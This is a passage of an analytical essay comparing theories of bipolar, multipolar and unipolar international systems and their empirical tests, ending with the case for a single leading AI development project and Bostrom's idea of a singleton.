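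Attrition alone could produce this result. If each of five powers had a 1 percent chance every year of dropping out, and no new powers appeared, one would expect only two or three to remain after seventy years. Europe kept several great powers for longer because new ones appeared. Spain, Sweden and the Netherlands stopped being great powers, but Russia and Prussia rose in the eighteenth century, and the United States and Japan joined by about 1900. The long-run forecast therefore depends on how easily new powers can rise, which has little to do with the number of pairs of powers or how states divide their attention.

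Their other reservation concerned nuclear weapons. In a footnote, they excluded radical changes in the quantity or effectiveness of weapons from their argument. In their conclusion, they hoped that a gradual move to more powers in the 1960s might buy "some valuable time to seek some more dependable bases for world order," but only if the spread of nuclear weapons was slowed or controlled.

This condition is hard to meet, because a state that wants to be independent of the superpowers has a strong reason to build its own bomb. France tested its first in 1960, partly because President de Gaulle doubted that the Americans would risk their own cities to defend French ones. China, which had broken with Moscow, tested its first in October 1964, six months after the paper appeared. Deutsch and Singer wanted more independent powers without more nuclear powers, but the two states that did most to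 loosen the Cold War blocs in the 1960s both became nuclear powers.

### Waltz's reply and Rosecrance's compromise

Waltz agreed that more powers divide each government's attention, but he thought this caused miscalculation, the danger he feared most. On this view, every government among five powers has to judge ten relationships correctly, including the six it is not part of.

British planning in the 1930s fits both accounts. In late 1937 the chiefs of staff warned that Britain could not protect itself and its empire against Germany, Italy and Japan at once, and urged the government to reduce the number of its potential enemies. Divided attention restrained Britain, much as Deutsch and Singer would predict, but Germany used the time to rearm.

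Restraint calms two states that are arming only because they fear each other, but it gives an opportunity to a state that wants conquest. Deutsch and Singer's arithmetic applies to mutual fear, whereas Waltz's strongest example, Hitler, is a case of planned conquest. Neither side can show from the number of powers alone which kind of rivalry is more common or which kind the next one will be.

The American political scientist Richard Rosecrance took a middle position in *Bipolarity, multipolarity, and the future* (1966), seeing advantages and drawbacks in both two powers and many. In Haas's summary, everything in a bipolar world becomes political, crises are frequent, and there is no room for détente, an easing of tension. The two powers are so eager to expand that they will risk confrontation. A multipolar world has fewer arms races and less obsession with any one enemy, but it has more conflicts,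 and their outcomes are harder to predict.

Rosecrance was probably wrong about détente. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed agreements limiting their nuclear weapons while they were still the only two superpowers. Defenders of Rosecrance could credit looser blocs and Washington's use of its new contacts with China to put pressure on Moscow, but neither looser alliances nor a third country's involvement requires more than two great powers. The claim about fewer arms races is also doubtful, since if a state's total reaction to its rivals is fixed, dividing it among more of them does not slow the general race.

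Rosecrance proposed a compromise, "bi-multipolarity", in which two superpowers coexist with several weaker independent states. The superpowers would contain conflicts in other regions, and the weaker states would act as buffers and mediators between the superpowers. West Germany came close to this role in 1970, when Chancellor Willy Brandt signed a treaty with Moscow that accepted Europe's postwar borders and helped bring about détente. West Germany remained an American ally throughout, which suggests that a state can be a useful mediator without being fully independent.

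Containing regional wars proved harder. When Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, each superpower flew weapons to its own side before the two jointly backed a ceasefire. Near the end of the war, the Soviet Union threatened to send troops, and the United States put its forces on worldwide alert. Rosecrance's superpowers would have to restrain the same clients they were arming against each other.

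## The case that one dominant power keeps the peace

Some scholars think peace is most likely when one state is far ahead of the rest. They see rough equality as the danger, whereas Waltz thought two evenly matched rivals could live together safely, and Deutsch and Singer thought several could.

### When a challenger catches up

The American political scientist A. F. K. Organski published this argument in 1958 and called it power transition theory. He pictured world politics as a pyramid, with a dominant nation at the top and the great powers, middle powers and small states below it. The dominant nation has the most influence over the rules of trade and diplomacy. Trouble comes from countries that are both "powerful and dissatisfied". In a passage reproduced in the P2P Foundation's *A. F. K. Organski's Power Transition Theory*, he writes that these countries usually reach full strength after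 others have set up the international order and shared out its benefits.

A major war needs a challenger that is both strong enough to change the international rules by force and dissatisfied enough to try. Either side may start the war. According to *Deficiency of Disparity*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, a declining leader may strike before the challenger catches up. The article cites the United States overtaking Britain as a transition that stayed peaceful because the Americans were satisfied with the existing order.

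Satisfaction is hard to measure in advance, and analysts may call a country satisfied just because it did not fight. Waltz points out in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that bitterness between Britain and the United States grew in the late nineteenth century, and that both sides at times seriously considered war.

Organski and Jacek Kugler developed the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980), which traced major wars to differences in growth between the two strongest nations rather than to the balance of power. Researchers in this tradition usually treat two countries as near parity when the challenger has between 80 and 120 percent of the leader's power. If the leader's economy grows by 2 percent a year and the challenger's by 6, the challenger moves through that range in about ten years. If the challenger's economy grows by only 3 percent, this takes about 42 years.

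Organski predicted in the 1960s that China would one day challenge the United States, according to World Politics Review's *A Second Tour Through the ‘Second World’*. He also expected Moscow to side with Washington, which has not happened. Whether the dangerous period has arrived depends on how one measures the Chinese economy. By Mohan's figure, China has not yet entered that period, while by Lind's it has already left it.

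Waltz and Organski can both claim the Cold War as evidence. Waltz argues that the long peace held because there were two superpowers. Organski's followers can reply that the Soviet economy was always much smaller than the American one, so the challenger never came close to catching up. But the Soviets matched American military spending, so this reply works only if economic size matters more than military strength. A contest between two great powers with equal economies would be a better test of the two theories.

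Gilpin (1988), in *The Theory of Hegemonic War*, traces a similar idea to Thucydides, the Greek historian of the war between Athens and Sparta. A hegemonic war is a war over who leads the whole system. Gilpin calls a system stable if changes can happen without threatening the vital interests of the dominant states. It becomes unstable when economic and technological change erodes the hierarchy and undermines the leader. On this reading, the growth of Athens caused the war, and the quarrel over Corcyra, which Wayman used to show how allies drag their leaders into war, only triggered it.

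### Wohlforth's argument for American dominance

Organski and Gilpin were mostly interested in how dominance ends. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, looked at the period while it lasts and argued that unipolarity is both durable and peaceful.

Wohlforth's argument starts from the size of the American lead. Updated figures in *U.S. Strategy in a Unipolar World* (Wohlforth 2002) show that the United States accounted for 55 percent of defense spending, 80 percent of military research and development, and 43 percent of economic output among the seven strongest states. Its military spending took only 3 to 4 percent of its GDP. Earlier leaders had been either great naval and commercial powers or great land powers, but never both.

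A lead this large removes hegemonic rivalry, the contest for leadership of the whole system. No other state can base its policy on beating the United States in a war or a long competition, so none has much reason to try. The danger Organski described disappears while the challenger is far behind.

The lead also lowers the stakes of competition among the other major powers. If the United States is willing to take sides in their quarrels, everyone knows which side will win, so they gain less from arming against a neighbor. Washington can also keep up alliances that make such arming unnecessary. In a later article, Wohlforth added that states have less reason to fight over status when their ranking is clear. He was more cautious about quarrels between regional powers, or between a major power and a small state with no close ties to the United States. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine roughly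 fits the second case.

The last part of the argument is that other states do not combine against the leader because balancing is difficult, even against an aggressive state. Wohlforth illustrates this with Europe in 1811, after five coalitions against Napoleon had failed. Every country would benefit from stopping France whether or not it helped, so each was tempted to leave the effort to others. Russia cared more about local aims than about the balance of power in Europe, and Britain opposed its ambitions against the Ottoman Empire. An alliance strong enough to win would also have required its members to give up much of their freedom to act. Russia therefore collaborated with France until Napoleon invaded it in 1812, and the other powers joined the winning coalition only once France had visibly weakened.

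Wohlforth concludes that once the leading state is far enough ahead, balancing against it would do other states more harm than good, and that the United States has passed this threshold. Other states then do better by cooperating with the leader, or at least by not opposing it. But Wohlforth also defines a unipolar system as one in which the leader has passed this threshold. That makes it true by definition that no state can balance in a unipolar world, so the argument depends on whether the United States was ever that far ahead.

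His evidence is that most major powers cut military spending after the Cold War, and that partnerships such as the one between China and Russia never came close to matching American strength. This was a fair description of the 1990s. The exception in his table is China, whose spending rose from $14 billion to $23 billion between 1995 and 2000, in constant dollars. The rise was easy to overlook because China's spending was still less than a tenth of the American budget.

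### What depends on the oceans

Wohlforth thinks the United States removes hegemonic rivalry because of the size of its lead, not its location. In his view, it could remain the only pole even if it were in Eurasia, and even without nuclear weapons or modern international institutions. It would need to be only somewhat stronger, relative to its rivals, than Napoleon's France was.

The weakness of balancing depends much more on location. Oceans separate the United States from the other major powers, which are crowded together in and around Eurasia. An army across the border is more alarming than a stronger one overseas, so balancing against Washington would bring less security. States would also give up more independence, since their allies would be neighbors. A state that armed itself against the United States would frighten the countries around it first. When China builds up its navy, for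 example, Japan has a reason to spend more and to stay close to Washington.

Waltz agreed that distance makes a dominant power easier to accept. He quoted a European diplomat on who should lead in Europe: "We can agree on U.S. leadership, but not on one of our own." A dominant power in the middle of a continent would need a larger lead to be accepted in the same way. So would a dominant AI developer, because it has no such distance from its rivals.

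Distance weakens the rest of Wohlforth's argument, however, because a state protected by two oceans can withdraw its forces, and American protection keeps the other major powers from competing with each other. Wohlforth thought the main threat to the system was that the United States would fail to stay involved. Charles Kupchan, an American scholar writing in the same 2002 volume, thought that failure was likely. He noted that in 1999 the House of Representatives split 213 to 213 on a resolution endorsing the bombing of Yugoslavia, a war in which no American had yet died in combat. He expected the enthusiasm for military action after the attacks of September 2001 to fade, but the United States kept troops in Afghanistan until 2021.

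### Waltz on why it cannot last

Waltz called unipolarity the least durable of all configurations. He argued that a dominant power weakens itself by taking on too many tasks abroad, and that weaker states worry about its future behavior even if it is restrained now, because nothing obliges it to stay that way. He compared this worry with the American founders' distrust of unchecked power.

Waltz also thought that a state with no serious enemies acts on whim. During the Cold War, the Soviet threat kept American policy steady. Afterward, he argued, the United States ignored the war in Bosnia until Senator Robert Dole moved to make it a presidential campaign issue. It then expanded NATO into Eastern Europe, where Waltz thought the new members needed economic help rather than military protection. Many people in Poland and the Baltic states would now say that Russia's invasion of Ukraine proved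 him wrong about what they needed.

Waltz had to explain why nobody was balancing against the United States yet. He argued that earlier great wars had left several great powers, which could quickly form a new balance, while the Cold War left only one, so new powers would need time to grow. The candidates he named were China, Japan, the European Union or a German-led coalition, and eventually Russia. He said the change would come "in the blink of an eye" by historical standards.

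A forecast without a date is hard to refute. Layne, another realist, gave a date in 1993 when he predicted that several great powers would return between 2000 and 2010, but no state had caught up with the United States by 2010. Toft (2025), in *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity*, dates the shift to two poles to the late 2010s. If that is right, unipolarity lasted a little over 25 years, a shorter time than either the Cold War system or the older European one, which is consistent with Waltz's ranking. Brooks and Wohlforth have since called unipolarity an inadequate concept for tracking change in America's position, although they still expect the United States to remain the only superpower for a long time.

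American dominance faded sooner than Wohlforth expected, as Waltz had predicted, but not clearly for the reasons Waltz gave. No coalition formed against the United States, and American wars did not ruin its economy. China grew, largely by selling goods to the United States and its allies. This looks more like Organski's account, in which a country rises because its economy grows faster. In his theory, a peaceful period under one dominant power may only postpone the danger, because the greatest risk comes at the end of the period.

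### The wars of the dominant power

In *Unrest Assured*, Monteiro measures how often a dominant power fights. He counts the years each great power spent at war with another state, and a year with two great powers counts as two "great-power years".

| | Several great powers, 1816–1945 | Two, 1946–1989 | One, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Years at war | 143 | 14 | 13 |
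| Share at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |

The United States was at war for 13 of those last 22 years. Monteiro calculates that the period accounts for less than a tenth of American history but more than a quarter of the country's time at war.

Monteiro argues that the wars happened partly because weak states without a protector could not tell what the United States would tolerate. Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 expecting Washington to accept it. After the defeat, its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained that "We don't have a patron anymore." A weak state without a patron has a strong reason to seek nuclear weapons, which gives the dominant power a strong reason to attack before the weak state gets them. This can happen even if the dominant power only wants to preserve the status quo, a strategy Monteiro calls defensive dominance. Weak states have more to fear from offensive dominance, in which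 the dominant power tries to change borders, governments or alignments in its favor. He dates the American shift to this strategy in the Middle East to late 2001.

Wohlforth (2012) replied that unipolarity is "The Most Peaceful. Ever." He argued that the years after 1990 were the best since the seventeenth century in number of wars, deaths, military spending relative to the economy and a person's chance of dying in organized violence. He thought Monteiro's measure was a convoluted way of saying "Iraq and Afghanistan", and added that well over 90 percent of the casualties and costs of American wars since 1990 came from fighting insurgents there. Monteiro's theory is about wars between states, so it does not cover that fighting.

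Wohlforth is right that the 59 percent rests on very little evidence, since Afghanistan alone accounts for 11 of the 13 years. Comparing one state with an average over many is also misleading, because the average for 1816–1945 includes powers that fought rarely. It is fairer to compare the United States with its own Cold War record. The country fought in Korea from 1950 to 1953 and in Vietnam from 1965 to 1973, or 13 of the 44 years of bipolarity (30 percent). By this comparison, its share of years at war doubled after the Cold War instead of nearly quadrupling. That is still a large increase, although the wars in Korea and Vietnam were far deadlier.

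Wohlforth's measure is better for judging how likely people anywhere are to die in a war, while Monteiro's is better for judging how often the strongest state will use force when no equal can stop it. Monteiro's is closer to the worry about power concentration.

### How large a lead, and how it is used

Wohlforth conceded in the same reply that his original argument was incomplete. The size of the American lead could explain why nobody challenged the United States, but peace among the other major powers also required Washington to choose to protect them. Monteiro makes the same point with the case of disengagement, in which the dominant power withdraws and lets others change borders and alliances as they like. Wars between major powers then become possible again. They may be possible even when the dominant power is active abroad. India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought over Kargil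 in Kashmir in 1999 while the United States was bombing Yugoslavia.

If the dominant power's lead is small, a challenger may soon reach parity. If the lead is so large that the dominant power can control how every other state behaves abroad, Monteiro no longer calls the system unipolar, because the other states have lost their independence. Such a world might have no wars between states, but only because no state could refuse the dominant power's orders. Between these extremes, a larger lead makes a challenge less likely but also makes it easier for the dominant power to attack states that resist.

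Restraint would avoid many of those attacks, and Wohlforth thinks unipolarity permitted the American interventions but did not require them. In 2012 he hoped that the Iraq war might make the United States more cautious, as Vietnam had. For some years it seemed to. President Obama drew back from bombing Syria in 2013, and President Trump called off a strike on Iran in 2019. But nothing outside the United States forced it to stay cautious, and in February 2026 it went to war with Iran.

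In 2011 Monteiro named Iran and North Korea as the weak states most determined to resist. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the United States has not attacked it. Iran had no bomb, and no great power fought on its side. If China was a second pole by 2026, as Lind's count implies, then a weak state can lack a protector even in a world with two poles, and Monteiro can claim only that protectors are harder to find in a world with one.

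## What the history of wars shows about the number of great powers

Supporters of each of the three theories tend to cite the stretch of history that fits it. From about 1970, political scientists tried to avoid this selectivity by listing every war over a long period and checking whether war became more or less common as the distribution of power changed. Most of them used the Correlates of War project, a database that Singer began building at the University of Michigan in the 1960s. It covers wars between states since 1816 that caused at least 1,000 battle deaths.

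### Three early counts

Haas wanted more cases than modern Europe offered, so *International Subsystems* compares about twenty regional systems from Europe, Asia and Hawaii. He sorted them by number of poles and matched them with two older lists of wars, one by Richardson and one by the American scholar Quincy Wright. He found that systems with many powers had more wars, and that "bipolarity brings fewer but longer wars."

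But his method was weak. He had 33 measures of power and alliances and up to 19 of war, more than twice as many measures as cases, so some were bound to correlate by chance. In a last analysis of all his data, his codes for the number of poles carried no significant weight, which was one of his reasons for not printing that analysis. Including Hawaii also assumes that rival island chiefdoms respond to the number of powers in the same way as nuclear superpowers.

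In *Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War* (1972), Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey studied whether war depended on how unequal the great powers were, rather than on how many there were. They gave each great power a share of the group's combined population, industry and military strength, and measured the inequality of those shares every five years from 1820 to 1965. They reasoned that equal shares make the outcome of a war harder to foresee. That uncertainty might make governments cautious, or it might lead them to miscalculate, as Waltz believed. They found some support for the first idea in the nineteenth century, when the great powers fought less if power was evenly spread, and some for the second in the twentieth, when they fought less if it was concentrated. Unless someone can explain why the relationship reversed around 1900, it is little use for predicting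 the next century.

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita tested Deutsch and Singer's argument more directly in 1975. He grouped all states, large and small, into clusters by their alliances, treated each cluster as a pole, and counted the pairs of poles. In the twentieth century, more pairs tended to be followed by more war, the opposite of what Deutsch and Singer expected. The number of pairs had a correlation of 0.32 with the amount of war in the next five years, and the change in that number had a correlation of 0.52. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in war that each measure accounts for, about 10 and 27 percent.

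Wayman objected to counting minor states this way. In 1960 Finland and Mongolia formed the world's eleventh cluster, which raised the number of pairs of clusters from 45 to 55. Their cluster therefore counted for as much as NATO. Bueno de Mesquita's count made the 1950s one of the four most multipolar decades on record, while Wayman's count of the great powers' alliances made them the most polarized since the Napoleonic Wars. Wayman's result is much closer to how people at the time saw the decade.

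### Wayman's two kinds of bipolarity

Wayman thought the studies disagreed partly because they confused polarity with alliance polarization. He measured the two separately among the great powers, mostly at five-year intervals from 1815 to 1965. For power, he calculated the two strongest states' share of the great powers' combined strength, and called the system "power bipolar" when that share was more than half. For alliances, he divided the number of separate blocs and unattached powers by the number of great powers. In 1955, for example, the United States, Britain and France formed one bloc and the Soviet Union and China another, so the score would be two divided by five, or 0.4. A score of 1 means no great powers have formed a bloc.

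The measures of how power was distributed and how tight the alliances were in a given year were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01.

Wayman expected power bipolarity to keep wars small, since the two leaders can do without their allies. His results fit this expectation:

| Share of strength held by the two strongest powers | Share of years | Share of great-power wars that began then | Wars of high magnitude |
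|---|---|---|---|
| More than half (power bipolar) | 66% | 73% | about a quarter |
| Half or less (power multipolar) | 34% | 27% | about three-quarters |

Magnitude is the sum of the months each state involved spent at war. Wars were slightly more frequent when power was bipolar, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Haas, however, had found fewer and longer wars under bipolarity. The large wars under power multipolarity include both world wars, and moving the cutoffs weakens the relationship.

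The larger problem is that this measure does not capture what Waltz meant by bipolarity. Two-thirds of the 150 years Wayman studied count as power-bipolar, but only 20 of the 150 came after 1945, so about 80 of the power-bipolar years must fall in a period that Waltz considered multipolar throughout. Wayman's finding is good evidence that wars stay smaller when two states hold most of the power, but weaker evidence about a world with only two great powers.

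His other hypothesis was that tight, opposed blocs make war more likely. The twentieth-century data fit this, as a loosening of the blocs tended to precede five years with less war (a correlation of −0.48). In the nineteenth century, a loosening tended to precede more war (0.31). Wayman suggested that rising hostility might explain the nineteenth-century result, because it may have led governments that expected trouble to leave their blocs and keep their options open, and then led to war.

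Wayman did not test this explanation, and there is another. The Crimean War of 1853–56 broke up the old partnership of Austria, Russia and Prussia. Austria then lost wars to France and Sardinia in 1859 and to Prussia and Italy in 1866, and no great power came to its aid in either. Loose alliances may have caused those wars by leaving Austria without a protector. If so, his advice to keep alliances loose would be dangerous for any state with a stronger neighbor.

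Wayman concluded that Waltz could be right about how large wars become, and Deutsch and Singer about how likely they are. The cross-cutting ties in Deutsch and Singer's argument depend on how states align. If both sides are right, the safest arrangement would be two dominant powers with loose alliances around them.

This settles only part of the dispute. Wayman thought Waltz and his opponents really disagreed about whether having several rivals makes governments calmer or more confused, and he could not settle that with his data. Waltz would also have to give up the claim that wars are less frequent with two great powers, and keep only the claim that they are smaller. Even Wayman's strongest correlations left more than half of the variation in war unexplained.

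### Europe before 1815

Waltz relied on three cases, the multipolar periods before each world war and the bipolar Cold War. Hopf (1991), in *Polarity, the Offense-Defense Balance, and War*, thought three cases were too few and studied another change in polarity, in Europe between 1495 and 1559. Several great powers competed until 1521. After that he counted two, because Charles V now ruled Spain, Austria, the Low Countries and much of Italy. If Waltz was right, wars should have become clearly rarer, but they continued at much the same rate.

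Manus Midlarsky, another political scientist, replied to this in an exchange with Hopf, published as *Polarity and International Stability*. He proposed that the effect of polarity depends on the scarcity of what states compete for. This might save the theory, but it also means that the number of great powers alone is not enough to predict how much war there will be.

Hopf's own explanation for the amount of war was the offense-defense balance, which Christensen and Snyder had also used to explain how alliances fail. He also considered whether conquered land makes the conqueror stronger. In his view, the amount of war did not change much in 1521 because neither of these factors did.

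The offense-defense balance predicts war no better over a longer period. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon 1997) compares European wars before the French Revolution with those between 1815 and 1914. The earlier wars usually lasted for years without a decision, while the later ones were short and decisive, which suggests that the advantage had shifted from defense to attack. Yet the earlier wars were more frequent and on average bloodier. Fearon thought that leaders became more careful once a lost war could bring an enemy army to their capital and end their rule.

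Fearon's comparison is also a problem for both Waltz and his opponents. Europe had about five great powers in both the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, so their number cannot explain why the nineteenth was much more peaceful.

### Was the long peace luck?

Historians call the years after 1945 the "long peace" because the superpowers never fought a declared war with each other. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) asked whether this peace was long enough to need an explanation. He studied 95 wars that began between 1823 and 2003 and classed the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as large. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years. Five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

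Clauset then simulated many alternative histories. He kept the year in which each war began but drew its size at random from the whole record, as though nothing had changed in 1945. In 62 percent of these histories, some stretch of 64 years or more was at least as peaceful as the real one. The sizes of wars vary so widely that long quiet periods are normal. By his estimate, the postwar pattern would have to last about another hundred years to rule out chance by the usual statistical standard.

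Other researchers disagree. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) uses a different dataset for 1816 to 2007 and finds some evidence of a real decline in the risk of dying in battle from 1947 onward. But Clauset warns that dividing battle deaths by a fast-growing world population nearly always makes violence seem to decline.

Clauset's test covers wars between any states, but the polarity theories are mainly about great powers. Between 1816 and 1945 great powers fought each other in eight or nine wars, about one every 15 years. If such wars began at random at that rate, the chance of none in the 44 years from 1946 to 1989 would be about 5 percent, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. Europe's great powers also went 43 years without fighting each other, from 1871 to 1914, when there were at least five of them.

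There were also exceptions during the Cold War. The Correlates of War project counts China as a great power from 1950, and Chinese and American armies fought each other in Korea from that year. Soviet pilots also fought American pilots there, and Washington and Moscow both avoided making this public. Their secrecy may be stronger evidence for Waltz's view that the superpowers were cautious than a complete absence of fighting would have been.

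### Two powers or two arsenals

If the long peace was more than luck, the two obvious explanations are that the world had two great powers and that it had nuclear weapons. Both conditions arose at almost the same time.

Waltz answered in 1964 that the order of events favored bipolarity, because the superpowers were already dealing with each other cautiously before both had nuclear arsenals. When the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways into West Berlin in 1948, the United States sent supplies by air instead of forcing its way through, and the Soviets did not shoot down the planes. The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in August 1949.

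This shows that caution did not require two nuclear arsenals, but the Americans already had one, and Stalin may have left the planes alone because of it. American restraint is better evidence for Waltz, since the United States had little to fear from Soviet nuclear weapons until well into the 1950s. But it had also just fought the largest war in history, which is reason enough for caution.

By 1988 Waltz found it difficult to believe that bipolarity alone accounted for the peace, and called nuclear weapons "that other great force for peace." With conventional weapons, a government can sensibly attack if it thinks it will probably win, and it can usually survive losing. Before attacking a nuclear power, it has to be certain that the other side will not retaliate, so even a small chance of losing several cities is enough to deter it. Once a state can retaliate after any first strike, it gains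 nothing from more weapons.

Waltz concluded that the probability of major war between nuclear states "approaches zero". If that is right, the number of great powers can hardly affect it, since there is almost no risk left to reduce. Waltz wrote that "a unit-level change has dramatically reduced a structural effect", meaning that nuclear weapons had largely overridden the effect of how power is distributed among states. MacDonald, in *Saving Grace or Achilles Heel?*, argues that this makes neorealism vulnerable, because a theory about the structure of the system has to rely on a weapon to explain its most important case. Waltz maintained in 2000 that nuclear weapons had not changed the basic condition of anarchy. That is true, but the dispute was about the number of great powers, and anarchy is the same whatever their number.

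Both superpowers kept building nuclear weapons long after each could survive a first strike and retaliate. Waltz called this a puzzle that only politics inside the two countries could solve. But he had argued that the typical fault of a two-power world was overreaction, including needless spending on arms, so by his own theory the buildup should not have been puzzling.

Nuclear weapons may also have made some crises worse. Stalin approved the invasion of South Korea shortly after the first Soviet test, and Khrushchev took risks over Berlin and Cuba after the Soviet Union had acquired ballistic missiles (The American Interest, 2018). The bomb may have made leaders more willing to start a crisis, though less willing to let it become a war.

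Mueller, in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that another world war was unlikely with or without the bomb, because the United States and the Soviet Union were among the winners of 1945, had reason to be content with much of the postwar settlement, and remembered how destructive the last war had been. Mearsheimer, in *Back to the Future*, credited Europe's peace to bipolarity, to the rough military equality of the two superpowers, and to their large nuclear arsenals. In 1990 he expected more crises and wars in Europe if the superpowers left. The American army stayed, so the wars in Yugoslavia and Ukraine do not properly test his forecast. Organski's followers would deny that the superpowers' equality helped keep the peace.

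The years after 1991 help to distinguish between the explanations, because the Soviet Union disappeared while nuclear weapons remained. Russia, China and the United States have not fought each other since. One would expect this if nuclear weapons kept the peace, and it shows that peace did not need two superpowers. But it also fits Wohlforth's view that American dominance kept the peace, and Mueller's view that the great powers no longer wanted to fight.

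### When one of two powers declines

Dale Copeland, in a 2000 volume of *Cornell Studies in Security Affairs*, argued that two-power systems can be more dangerous than those with several. He thought Waltz's theory was too static, because the number of great powers stays the same for decades and so cannot explain why a system moves from peace to war. Copeland looked at whether a great power expects to decline. A strong state that foresees a deep and unavoidable decline may prefer to fight now, while it can still win. A rising state has no reason to hurry, since it will be stronger later. This is his main objection to Organski, who expected the challenger to attack as it caught up.

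The number of great powers determines how strong a declining state must be before it attacks. With several, it may have to fight a coalition, and the powers that stay out gain while the others exhaust themselves. It is therefore likely to attack only if it is much stronger than any single rival, as Copeland thought Germany was in 1914 and 1939. With two, it has only one opponent to beat and no third power can profit, so it may attack even if the two are equal, and sometimes even if it is weaker.

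Copeland's evidence includes three older two-power contests, between Sparta and Athens, Carthage and Rome, and France and the Habsburgs. Each ended in a major war between rivals of roughly equal strength. If one accepts these cases, the Cold War is the only one of the four contests that did not end in a major war, and the only one with nuclear weapons.

Not everyone would class the Greek system, or Europe during the contest between France and the Habsburgs, as bipolar. Wayman classed the Greek system as multipolar. France and the Habsburgs competed during the years Hopf studied, when the Ottoman Empire was strong enough to besiege Vienna, so there were at least three great powers if the Ottomans are included.

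Early in the Cold War, the United States was far ahead of the Soviet Union and expected to lose part of its lead. Some Americans reasoned as Copeland's theory would predict. In the late 1940s and early 1950s, according to The American Interest, some strategists and the philosopher Bertrand Russell advocated a preventive war before the Soviet Union had usable nuclear weapons. The United States did not attack, which counts against the strongest version of Copeland's argument, though he claims only that decline makes war more likely.

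The Soviet Union is a harder case for Copeland's theory. The Soviet economy was falling further behind the American one in the 1980s, and Soviet leaders knew it. The theory implies that a declining state in a two-power system is dangerous, but Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to cut missiles, let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall in 1989, and accepted a united Germany in NATO. Copeland's defenders can reasonably answer that nuclear weapons made a preventive war suicidal, but then nuclear weapons, rather than the number of powers, explain the outcome.

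The same events were a problem for Waltz, who wrote in 1988 that the Cold War would last as long as the structure of postwar international politics did. It was over by the end of 1990, a year before the Soviet Union broke up. Waltz's defenders could say that Soviet weakness was already changing the structure, but there were still two superpowers by the usual measure, military strength.

*The long peace, the end of the cold war* (Lebow, 1994) argued that realists explained the Soviet retreat only after it had happened, and that leaders on both sides changed their behavior because they feared the consequences of anarchy and wanted to escape them. The industrial democracies had already stopped preparing for war against each other. Structure may still matter, since Gorbachev might not have made such concessions if the Soviet economy had been growing quickly. But Lebow's argument shows that two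 leaders in the same position can respond to decline in opposite ways, and the number of great powers cannot be used to predict which way they will choose.

### What so few cases can support

There has been only one bipolar system among modern great powers, and nuclear weapons existed throughout it. Wayman measured it every five years, but the repeated measurements do not add cases, because those for 1950 and 1955, for example, describe the same two superpowers.

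The long peace is some evidence that something made great-power war rarer after 1945, but it is no evidence about whether the cause was having two powers or having nuclear weapons. Suppose that having two powers halved the rate of great-power war, from one every 15 years to one every 30. The chance of 44 years without such a war would rise from about 5 percent to about 23 percent, making the long peace more than four times as likely as it would be with no change. But if nuclear weapons halved the rate instead, the chance would be the same 23 percent.

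Older history adds more cases, but they are less comparable. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* studies systems with three powers, including China's Three Kingdoms in the third century and its rival dynasties in the sixth. Both ended when one state conquered the others. The Warring States period, which had seven major states, ended the same way, so this outcome was not unique to systems with three.

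The Cold War is also a poor guide for a government deciding how many great powers to prefer. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* attributes American enthusiasm for a new two-power contest with China to the US victory in the last one, but the Soviet Union also faced a single rival and lost.

Smaller uses of force are common enough to count. In *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention*, Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft (2025) found that American interventions abroad were more frequent after 1990 than during the Cold War. This finding supports Monteiro's claim that a dominant power fights often, and unlike his own figure, it does not rest mostly on one war. But it compares only two periods in one country's history. The attacks of September 2001, for example, also came after 1990, and a count of interventions cannot separate their effect from that of having no rival.

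## One leading AI developer

The case for one leading AI developer resembles Wohlforth's case for American dominance, because a leader with no close rival has nobody to race. Waltz's objection to unchecked power applies to both cases.

People use "one developer" for different arrangements. Most American proposals would combine the leading American companies, or at least their most advanced work, in one project under the government. China would keep its own developers, so the world would still have at least two leading projects. Other proposals would have a group of countries run one international project and ban the most advanced AI training outside it. The most extreme arrangement is a single authority over the whole world. An argument for one of these may not support the others. For example, a national project could end the race between American companies but not the race with China.

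### What one project could do with its lead

Suppose the best American company is two months ahead of its nearest American competitor and eight months ahead of the best Chinese company. If it stops to study a model that behaves strangely, that competitor passes it after two months. A single project combining the American companies could stop for nearly eight months and still be ahead. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning holds whenever American companies are closer to each other than to their Chinese rivals, as they appear to be in December 2026.

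Combining the companies could also lengthen the lead. Suppose three equal companies pool their chips, and the computing power used for the largest models normally grows fourfold each year. The combined project would have three times as many chips as each company had alone, which equals about nine and a half months of ordinary growth. The project could use the extra time when its models approach human ability and mistakes become most dangerous.

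A single project would also have fewer places to guard. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without having paid to develop it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American laboratories. Outsiders can't easily check this claim, but few specialists doubt that the companies are targets. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which found that companies may be unable to protect their weights from determined states without government help.

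Foreign governments would also have only one organization to inspect if they wanted to check that the United States was keeping a promise. Some supporters add that each extra project creates another chance of disaster.

### Bostrom's singleton

The most general version of the idea is the singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level." This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxes. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that so many people follow and enforce that nobody gains by breaking it.

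Any singleton can solve coordination problems that separate powers may not be able to solve. Bostrom's first example is the arms race, which a singleton can stop but separate powers may continue because each is afraid to stop alone.

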